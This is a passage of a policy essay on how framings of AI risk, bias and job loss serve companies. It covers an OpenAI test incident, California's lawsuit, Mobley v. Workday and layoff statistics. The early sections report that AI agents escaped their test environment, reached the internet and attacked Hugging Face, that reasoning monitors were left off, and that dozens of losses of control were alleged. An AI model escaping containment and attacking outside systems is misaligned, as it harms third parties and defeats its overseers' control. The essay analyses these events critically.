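Much of the support for the second account, a failure of containment, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the attack. The company already had software that monitors a model's reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

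These admissions are damaging under Hand's test because using existing monitors would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards that make models refuse to hack, since refusals hide what a model can do. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which needn't limit the model at all. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

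It is less clear how OpenAI found out. In its July statement, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the activity. Its August report dates the alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. Dated internal messages could probably resolve this.

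METR's investigation can't settle who was to blame, because it dealt with the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI also chose the period under review and could remove non-public information. Instead of a fee, METR took its usual free access to models, which was worth about $400,000 this time. It admits having worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. But the best independent evidence is about the agents, and most of the evidence about managers' conduct comes from OpenAI itself.

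In the third account, the attack is a warning to everyone. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and predicts that other developers' models will soon have similar abilities. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by complaining that the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The complaint has some truth, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real outside systems. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also calls the attack a major warning shot.

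OpenAI also acted on the warning to some extent by keeping its largest planned training run on hold. But in the week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington to press for the rapid release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That model took part in the attack, though Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

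A warning to a whole industry can be accurate and still protect the company that issues it, because people are less likely to blame one company for a problem that all of them share. American courts have long been wary of companies using this as a defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand wrote that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

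### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Iowa's attorney general had made a similar charge for a coalition of states, blaming a badly managed security test (Iowa Attorney General).

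OpenAI's best answer on foreseeability is that it had tested the isolated environment, and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and an attack on outsiders is a fairly obvious way for a hacking test to go wrong. Bonta also uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence of what the company knew.

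Bonta rejects the word "rogue" without playing down the danger. He quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and he blames the company for running that risk. The existential framing can therefore put more blame on a developer, if the speaker mentions the developer's role.

The dispute over disclosure may hurt OpenAI more than the attack itself. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the others may have been trivial, but Bonta says he can't tell because OpenAI refused to give details of them all. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports.

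The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than modern AI. It seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices or give up profits could cost it far more.

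Hugging Face itself isn't a plaintiff. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called the agents' autonomy "mind-blowing", and OpenAI enrolled the company in a programme that gives defenders access to its models. Criminal law may not hold anyone responsible either. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins observes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. If the agents can't be guilty and the company didn't know, there is no one to charge with hacking, the most natural criminal charge.

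Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so they could revive the "rogue" account by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the system did.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick worries that the same account also leads legislators to the wrong remedy. She criticises the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure. She argues that a power to shut down models addresses a machine that is too powerful, when the problem was a careless company. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, and liability for harm to third parties. The bill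 would also require incident reports, so her contrast is too sharp, but the bill leaves out the audits and the liability.

### "Regulate uses, not models"

The misuse framing supports regulating what people do with AI and leaving the building of models alone. Investors and developers used this argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and allowed the attorney general to sue those that didn't.

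Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and Meta, which was then releasing its models for anyone to download. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes sense to regulate each of those products, but that the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to build a bomb.

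The argument is strongest for downloadable models. Their developers can't see what people do with the copies or switch them off, so unlimited liability for every copy could make release too risky. SB 1047 addressed part of this objection. Its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and it excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

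Developers and their investors benefit if the law covers only how AI is used, because deployers and users then carry more of the cost. Victims may lose too, because a fraudster who has spent the stolen money can't pay it back, while the company that supplied the voice-cloning software may be able to.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the policy that was easier to overlook in 2024. The harm happened before any customer had used the main model involved. A supporter could reply that testing is a use, and that the law should hold OpenAI responsible as the user. That would close the gap, but it would mean regulating how developers test their models, which is much of what SB 1047's opponents wanted to avoid. The bill would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request.

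Legislators have since proposed changes in both directions.

| Measure | Effect on developers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate | Protects them from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, if they publish technical details and weren't reckless | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Makes them liable for defective AI systems as products, and stops them from escaping through their terms of use | Introduced September 2025 |
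| AB 316, California | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Protects developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety reports | Introduced 2026 |

The idea behind the RISE Act is sensible, since doctors are trained to check advice before acting on it. It works less well when a doctor has no way to tell that the model is wrong.

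The Illinois bill goes much further. It defines a disaster as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it covers disasters caused by a person who uses a model to build a weapon or by a model that, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A company that skipped the $2 million of monitoring in the earlier example would be negligent but perhaps not reckless, so it could escape liability whether the harm was put down to the user or to the model. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, so developers don't all want the same protection. In March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

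### When the user really is to blame

Users are mainly to blame for some harms. If a man clones his neighbour's voice to steal her savings, he chose the victim and told the lie, and he would probably have tried another method if the software hadn't existed. A developer that blocked every request a criminal might make would also refuse many honest ones, including those from security staff looking for weaknesses to fix. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, even participants, who had no company to defend, ranked users as slightly more responsible than developers before they read anything.

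Courts have long protected makers of general-purpose tools on similar grounds. Film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for customers who copied programmes with its video recorders, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The court limited that protection in 2005, when it held in a case against the file-sharing company Grokster that a company is liable if it promotes the unlawful use.

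Sony's defence suits some AI companies better than others. Sony sold a recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, much like a developer that releases a model for download. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on its own computers, can quickly change how ChatGPT behaves, and, if the Raines are right, had software that flagged their son's messages while he was still alive.

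## Has the language of bias and ethics served companies too?

In December 2018, the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that companies had found a version of the bias framing they could accept, even though a company that sells a biased product can't easily blame a criminal customer or a runaway agent. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, they object to treating bias as a technical fault that engineers can measure and repair. Unfair decisions usually have social causes that better software won't remove, and a successful repair can even do harm. If a facial recognition system often fails on women of colour, engineers can add more of their photographs to the training data, but the police then have a better tool for watching them. Powles and Nissenbaum think that work on technical repairs leaves larger questions unasked,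 such as which systems anyone should build and who decides.

Zajko (2020) argues in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that sociologists have long described the problems now debated as AI bias in more specific terms, and thinks these debates should draw on what is known about how societies reproduce inequality.

### A hiring tool that passes its bias test

A hypothetical hiring tool shows what a bias metric can and can't detect. An employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool passes the most promising to a recruiter. The developer counts applicants as qualified if their records resemble those of employees whom managers rated highly. By that definition, the first version of the tool rejects 20 percent of qualified men and 40 percent of qualified women. The developer then removes details that hint at an applicant's sex and retrains the tool until the two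 rates match. Giving women a lower cut-off score would be quicker, but American law forbids separate cut-offs by sex in hiring.

| | Men | Women, first version | Women, retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counted as qualified | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Qualified but rejected | 80 (20 percent) | 100 (40 percent) | 50 (20 percent) |
| Unqualified but passed on | 60 (10 percent) | 30 (4 percent) | 75 (10 percent) |
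| All passed on | 380 (38 percent) | 180 (18 percent) | 275 (27.5 percent) |

Retraining gets 95 more women to a recruiter, but women still advance at only 72 percent of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, anything below 80 percent is a sign of discrimination. A developer that can choose which measure to publish could therefore truthfully report equal error rates for a tool that fails that test. The developer could also have equalised the error rates by making the tool worse for men, so that it wrongly rejected 40 percent of them too.

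The definition of "qualified" can hide a bigger problem. Suppose managers have underrated women for years, and 100 of the women the developer counts as unqualified would have done the job well. The retrained tool rejects 90 percent of unqualified women, so it probably rejects about 90 of those 100. It also rejects 50 of the 250 women counted as qualified. In total it turns away about 140 of 350 capable women, or 40 percent, while the developer's test shows 20 percent.

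This arithmetic doesn't settle whether the employer should use the tool at all. Recruiters might choose better without it, and an applicant might reasonably want an explanation for a rejection or a person to appeal to. A company can ask that question too. Amazon began building a recruiting tool in 2014 and found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected that fault but couldn't be sure there were no others, and the company abandoned the project, Reuters reported in 2018.

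### Who paid for "ethical AI"?

Critics call it ethics washing when a company makes public commitments to ethics instead of accepting binding rules or changing what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology firms of creating an "industry" of ethics washing by funding academic research, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He had just served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, where he helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He recalled that industry representatives and others insisted on removing the phrase "red lines".

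The most detailed account from inside the field is The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group. Ochigame argues that technology companies could accept voluntary principles, or laws requiring technical adjustments, but not laws restricting or banning a profitable product. In this account, talk of "fairness" suited the companies because it led to technical adjustments. In 2018 Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM announced ethical principles, responsible practices or software for detecting bias. When San Francisco and several other cities banned their own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that included bias tests.

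Washington passed such a law in 2020. It requires companies that supply facial recognition to state agencies to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias, and it generally requires police to get a warrant to use it for continuous surveillance. One of its sponsors in the state senate worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium, so the law was close to what Microsoft preferred. The warrant rule, however, goes well beyond a technical adjustment.

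Ochigame also provides internal evidence, which most charges of this kind lack. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, a group founded by five large technology companies, was preparing advice on a California law that would replace cash bail with software-based predictions about defendants. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software, and one of them complained in an email that the draft lent it support by treating its flaws as a technical matter that could be "solved with better data sets". The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, told a billionaire investor that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab didn't leave the group.

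These messages show what the academics thought of the companies. They are weaker evidence of what the companies intended because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the large firms in the Partnership sold bail software. The advice also had little lasting effect, since California's voters rejected the law in 2020. Ochigame also had a side in the dispute, having volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that campaigned against the software.

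Cynthia Dwork's recollection bears more directly on motive. Dwork was the lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising. She said managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building an advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes Dwork's own intentions were honest.

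Ochigame goes too far in describing AI ethics as a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, two decades before most of this money arrived. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) gives the opposite account, in which scholars developed the work on fairness and accountability while governments and companies promoted "safety", a vaguer goal that lets them leave structural harms alone. Deepak P. lists the leading conference on fairness and accountability among the scholarly efforts, but according to Ochigame, Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored it. Scholars probably supplied the ideas, and companies paid to spread the ones that suited them. Ochigame and Deepak P. wrote five years apart, and each was suspicious of the word that companies were using most at the time.

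### Research that companies didn't welcome

Companies would have no reason to resist bias research if it only helped them. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about 35 percent of the time on darker-skinned women. Microsoft, which made one of the programs, cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 21 percent to below 2 percent within months. Up to this point, the episode closely fits Powles and Nissenbaum's account, since Microsoft made its program more accurate and kept it.

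The focus on bias later cost companies business. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police departments until there was a national law. The protests were the immediate cause, but campaigners had spent two years citing the systems' unequal error rates. The finding that error rates were unequal had helped bring about the restriction on use that critics said a narrow focus on bias would prevent.

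Gebru was by then a leader of Google's ethical AI team. That same month, she argued in public with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, over a program that had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", as AI Myths' *AI can be objective or unbiased* recounts. Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing, and that faults in the data did not account for all the harms of machine learning.

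In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google over a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. She and her co-authors, who included the linguist Emily Bender, warned that these models absorb prejudice from their training text, use a great deal of energy and mislead people by producing fluent text without understanding it. They also asked whether developers should keep making the models bigger. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest.

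Google and Gebru still disagree about why she left. Google also objected to an email she had written criticising its treatment of women and minorities, so the paper may not have been the only cause. But Google had published plenty of research on fairness, including Gebru's own, and was already using language models in its search engine. A paper questioning whether to build larger models threatened its plans in a way that a bias metric didn't. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised, and the company later changed how it reviews research. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

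### *Mobley v. Workday*

Bias claims can also cost a company money in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and that every employer turned him down, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He argues that Workday's screening tools have a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intends it.

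Workday answered that it sells software and doesn't hire anyone for its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a 2024 order from the federal district court for Northern California, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", and she held that a software vendor can be one if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company wouldn't qualify merely because an employer used its program to sort applicants by age, since the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

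Lin explained the need for this rule by imagining a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but doesn't tell its customers. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know, and the vendor wouldn't be liable either unless it counted as their agent. Her ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so it decided who could be liable but not whether Workday's tools are biased.

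The court has since widened the case. In May 2025 it allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, a step for which he had only to clear a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday answers directly for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. In July she refused to let Workday take the age claims to an appeals court before trial, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

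Workday states publicly that it tests its AI for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the test data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data secret because its lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' records of applicants, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday must hand over demographic reports on its own workforce because it uses the same tools to hire.

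Maatman and his co-authors, whose law firm defends employers, advise other companies to run their bias tests under lawyers' direction too. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, because a company that had to give its opponents every bad result might stop testing. But it also lets a company advertise that it ran a test without ever revealing the result, which is a clear opportunity for ethics washing.

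Workday now relies on the lack of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of November 10, in which the company asks Judge Lin to reject the proposed class action and break up the group of 15,000. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the tools, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the records the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

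Workday's best point is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, the AI may not be what kept them out. But most job applications end that way, so a proper comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Applicants can't easily collect those figures. Deepak P. describes the same difficulty in a hypothetical hiring case, where the rejected person has to prove a bias that the system never displays. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

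### Who decides what counts as fair?

Workday has spent more than three years fighting a claim that its product discriminated against someone and that it owes that person damages. That claim uses the bias framing, so it is hard to argue that companies benefit from the framing as such. They benefit from a narrower version, in which bias is a measurable defect, the developer measures it, and the product stays on sale once the number is acceptable. Even this version helps some people, as it did the 95 women in the hiring example, but it becomes a problem when policymakers treat it as the whole subject.

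Reports by American state AI committees have mentioned bias more often than the concentration of power. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 18 reports that these committees had published. Half mentioned that AI can work less well for some groups, compared with 17 percent of the research documents in the AI Risk Repository. Only about one in six mentioned the concentration of power, compared with 41 percent of the documents. None mentioned AI systems pursuing goals of their own, so concern about extinction had not drawn the committees' attention away from bias.

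When the committees turned to remedies for bias, they reduced the problem to requiring risk assessments. They rarely asked what to do if a model can't be improved because the data don't exist, or because the unfairness lies in policing or housing itself, and they hardly considered slowing or refusing the use of AI. Industry was heavily involved in the discussions. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues don't show that these guests changed any recommendation, and the states had reasons of their own to prefer a mild remedy. Ten of the 18 committees wanted to use AI in government services, and 11 hoped for economic growth. A government that plans to buy an AI system benefits from treating bias this narrowly for much the same reason as the company that sells it.

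In Europe, the narrow version can gain legal force through technical standards. The European Union's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to check their training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. It doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable, and leaves much of that detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. Once the European Commission accepts one of their standards and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Whoever writes the standard could therefore decide whether equal error rates are enough for the retrained hiring tool to pass, even though its results are unequal.

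Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 members of the joint committee responsible for AI standards worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 percent represented civil society. The imbalance is at least partly innocent. The work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so richer employers can send more people, and engineers who build the systems know things that a rights group doesn't. National standards bodies also vote on the result. But how much unfairness the law should tolerate is a political judgement, and expertise in software doesn't qualify anyone to make it for other people.

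European legislators did decide for themselves whether to allow some uses of AI. They banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban applies even if a developer shows that the software makes errors equally often for men and women.

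## Who gains from predictions of mass job loss?

Four groups can gain from predictions of mass job loss. AI companies can present the wages their products would replace as a potential market, and employers can attribute layoffs to technology instead of to weak demand or past over-hiring. Unions gain an argument for bargaining rights, and politicians gain an issue to campaign on.

### Wages as a market

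In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. About 170 million Americans have a job or are looking for one, so a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would put another 10 million people out of work.

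Amodei offered this as a warning, but an AI company could earn the wages those people lose. Business Today (2026) reports the investor Howard Marks's reasoning. A tool that makes a worker 20 percent more productive is worth only a fraction of that worker's salary, while a system that does the whole job can compete for all of it. For an employee who costs $80,000 a year, the tool would be worth roughly $16,000 and the system up to $80,000.

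Anthropic reportedly planned to make a similar case to investors. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company would put its market at more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could complete, rather than on what businesses now spend on software. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that for a product that replaces people, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The $30 trillion is more than twice what all employees in the United States earn. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the figure as a mission statement, but thinks small investors may take it literally.

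Companies don't always base huge market estimates on the wages AI could replace, though. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that its market was worth $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces the $22.7 trillion to an estimate of the world's entire digital economy, which includes online shopping and telecommunications, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many workers SpaceX expects to replace.

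The finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls a similar estimate for SpaceX's AI business "more hallucination than estimate". In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* he calculates that Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue within ten years to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. If it earned all of that by replacing workers who cost $80,000 each, and charged their employers half as much, it would have to replace 30 million people. Anthropic could also earn money from tools that help workers, or from work nobody does today, but Damodaran observes that the scenarios with the largest AI markets also have heavy losses of well-paid jobs.

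AI companies that want to sell replacements for workers therefore benefit if employers and investors believe Amodei's forecast, but that doesn't establish his motive. Anthropic warned about extinction more strongly in public than in its share-offering documents, whereas Amodei's public warning about jobs matches the reported pitch. This match is some evidence that the company believes the forecast, though it would also be convenient for a company that didn't believe it.

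### What a job-loss forecast costs the company that makes it

A company that predicts mass layoffs gives governments a reason to tax it. Amodei himself suggested to Axios that governments might take about 3 percent of the revenue each time someone pays to use a model. Damodaran expects harsher measures, including rules that preserve jobs even where AI makes them obsolete, requirements that employers keep paying the people they lay off, and higher taxes on wealth and perhaps on AI income. All of these measures would shrink the market for AI that the company promotes with its forecast.

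Investors may not welcome the forecast either, because a company selling AI to other businesses needs those businesses to have customers. Damodaran describes a scenario by the research firm Citrini in which AI works well and spreads quickly, unemployment passes 10 percent by June 2028, and the stock market falls by almost 40 percent because well-paid people have lost their incomes.

Predictions of mass job loss may already do the AI industry more harm than good. Richter (2026), in *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall*, writes that AI founders and promoters who used to predict the end of office work have recently backed off. He also describes a Google report that found people use AI in occupations covering 88 percent of American employment, mostly as help with their work. Google has an interest in that message too, since workers are less likely to resist AI that helps them than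 AI that replaces them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, publicly disagreed with Amodei's forecast in 2025. The industry can profit both from frightening employers into buying AI and from reassuring everyone else, so neither message is much use as evidence about jobs.

In Amodei's account, the job losses result from progress in AI, which no single company can stop. He gives developers a duty to warn honestly and governments a duty to prepare, but he gives almost no role to the managers who will decide how many people to dismiss.

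### Do employers blame AI for ordinary layoffs?

Employers can make layoffs look efficient by attributing them to AI, instead of admitting that sales are weak or that they hired too many people. Critics call this "AI washing". Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were doing it, although he thought some of the displacement was real.

Layoffs at Block, a payments company, show how hard it is to separate job cuts caused by AI from cuts that correct over-hiring. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a cut from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and said that AI tools let smaller teams do more. Investors rewarded that explanation, and the share price jumped. But Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, and Dorsey conceded that it had over-hired during the pandemic, so both explanations are probably partly true.

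The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. The totals below are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures are from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey.

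| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| All other reasons | about 1,116,000 | about 550,000 |

Some of the rise in AI's share comes from a fall in job cuts attributed to other causes. Government cuts fell by 92 percent after the mass dismissals of 2025, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the total. If employers had announced as many cuts overall in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

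The monthly figures also fluctuate more than real displacement would. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure, and AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. Procter & Gamble probably contributed to the increase by announcing in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. The count includes such cuts when companies announce them, years before most of the jobs disappear, and some of those jobs may never be cut.

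More employers outside the technology industry now cite AI when they cut jobs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were tying AI to long-term plans for "how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Even so, employers blamed market and economic conditions for a third of November's cuts and AI for 28 percent. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast both advise employers to specify in their plans which work AI changes. Such detail makes a plan easier to check than a general remark about efficiency.

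All these numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to government surveys. In 2026, employers attributed an average of about 13,000 cuts a month to AI.

Companies cite AI less often in official layoff notices than in press announcements. American law requires large employers to warn the authorities before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. By early 2026 more than 150 companies, including Amazon, had filed notices and none had ticked it, Bloomberg reported. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. But after the company cut 14,000 office jobs that October, he said the reason was culture and not really AI,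 at least for the moment.

The empty boxes support the charge of AI washing, since executives seem more willing to credit AI when speaking to investors than on a government form. But ticking the box brings bad publicity and perhaps the attention of legislators, so an employer that really had replaced people might also leave it empty. Because employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role to investors and not to report it to the government, studies that don't depend on their explanations are more useful.

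### What employment studies found

Economists have looked for AI's effects in payrolls, tax records, résumés and surveys. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to official records of their pay and hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Storm, an economist who calls the AI industry "increasingly irrational", cites an international survey of firms by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, studied American unemployment.

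| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025 | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations | No effect on pay or hours; the data rule out an average effect above 1 percent |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | Monthly payrolls covering millions of Americans, to July 2025 | A 13 percent relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025 | 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms | Fewer junior staff at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer |
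| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | About 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Australia and Germany | Around 80 percent saw no effect on employment or productivity in three years |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026 | The US government's household survey | No clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations; signs of slower hiring of the young |

None of these studies found mass unemployment, and later figures don't show it either. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026 when forecasters expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true. Most of the studies also rely on data from before 2026, so they can't show the effects of the much more capable agents released since then.

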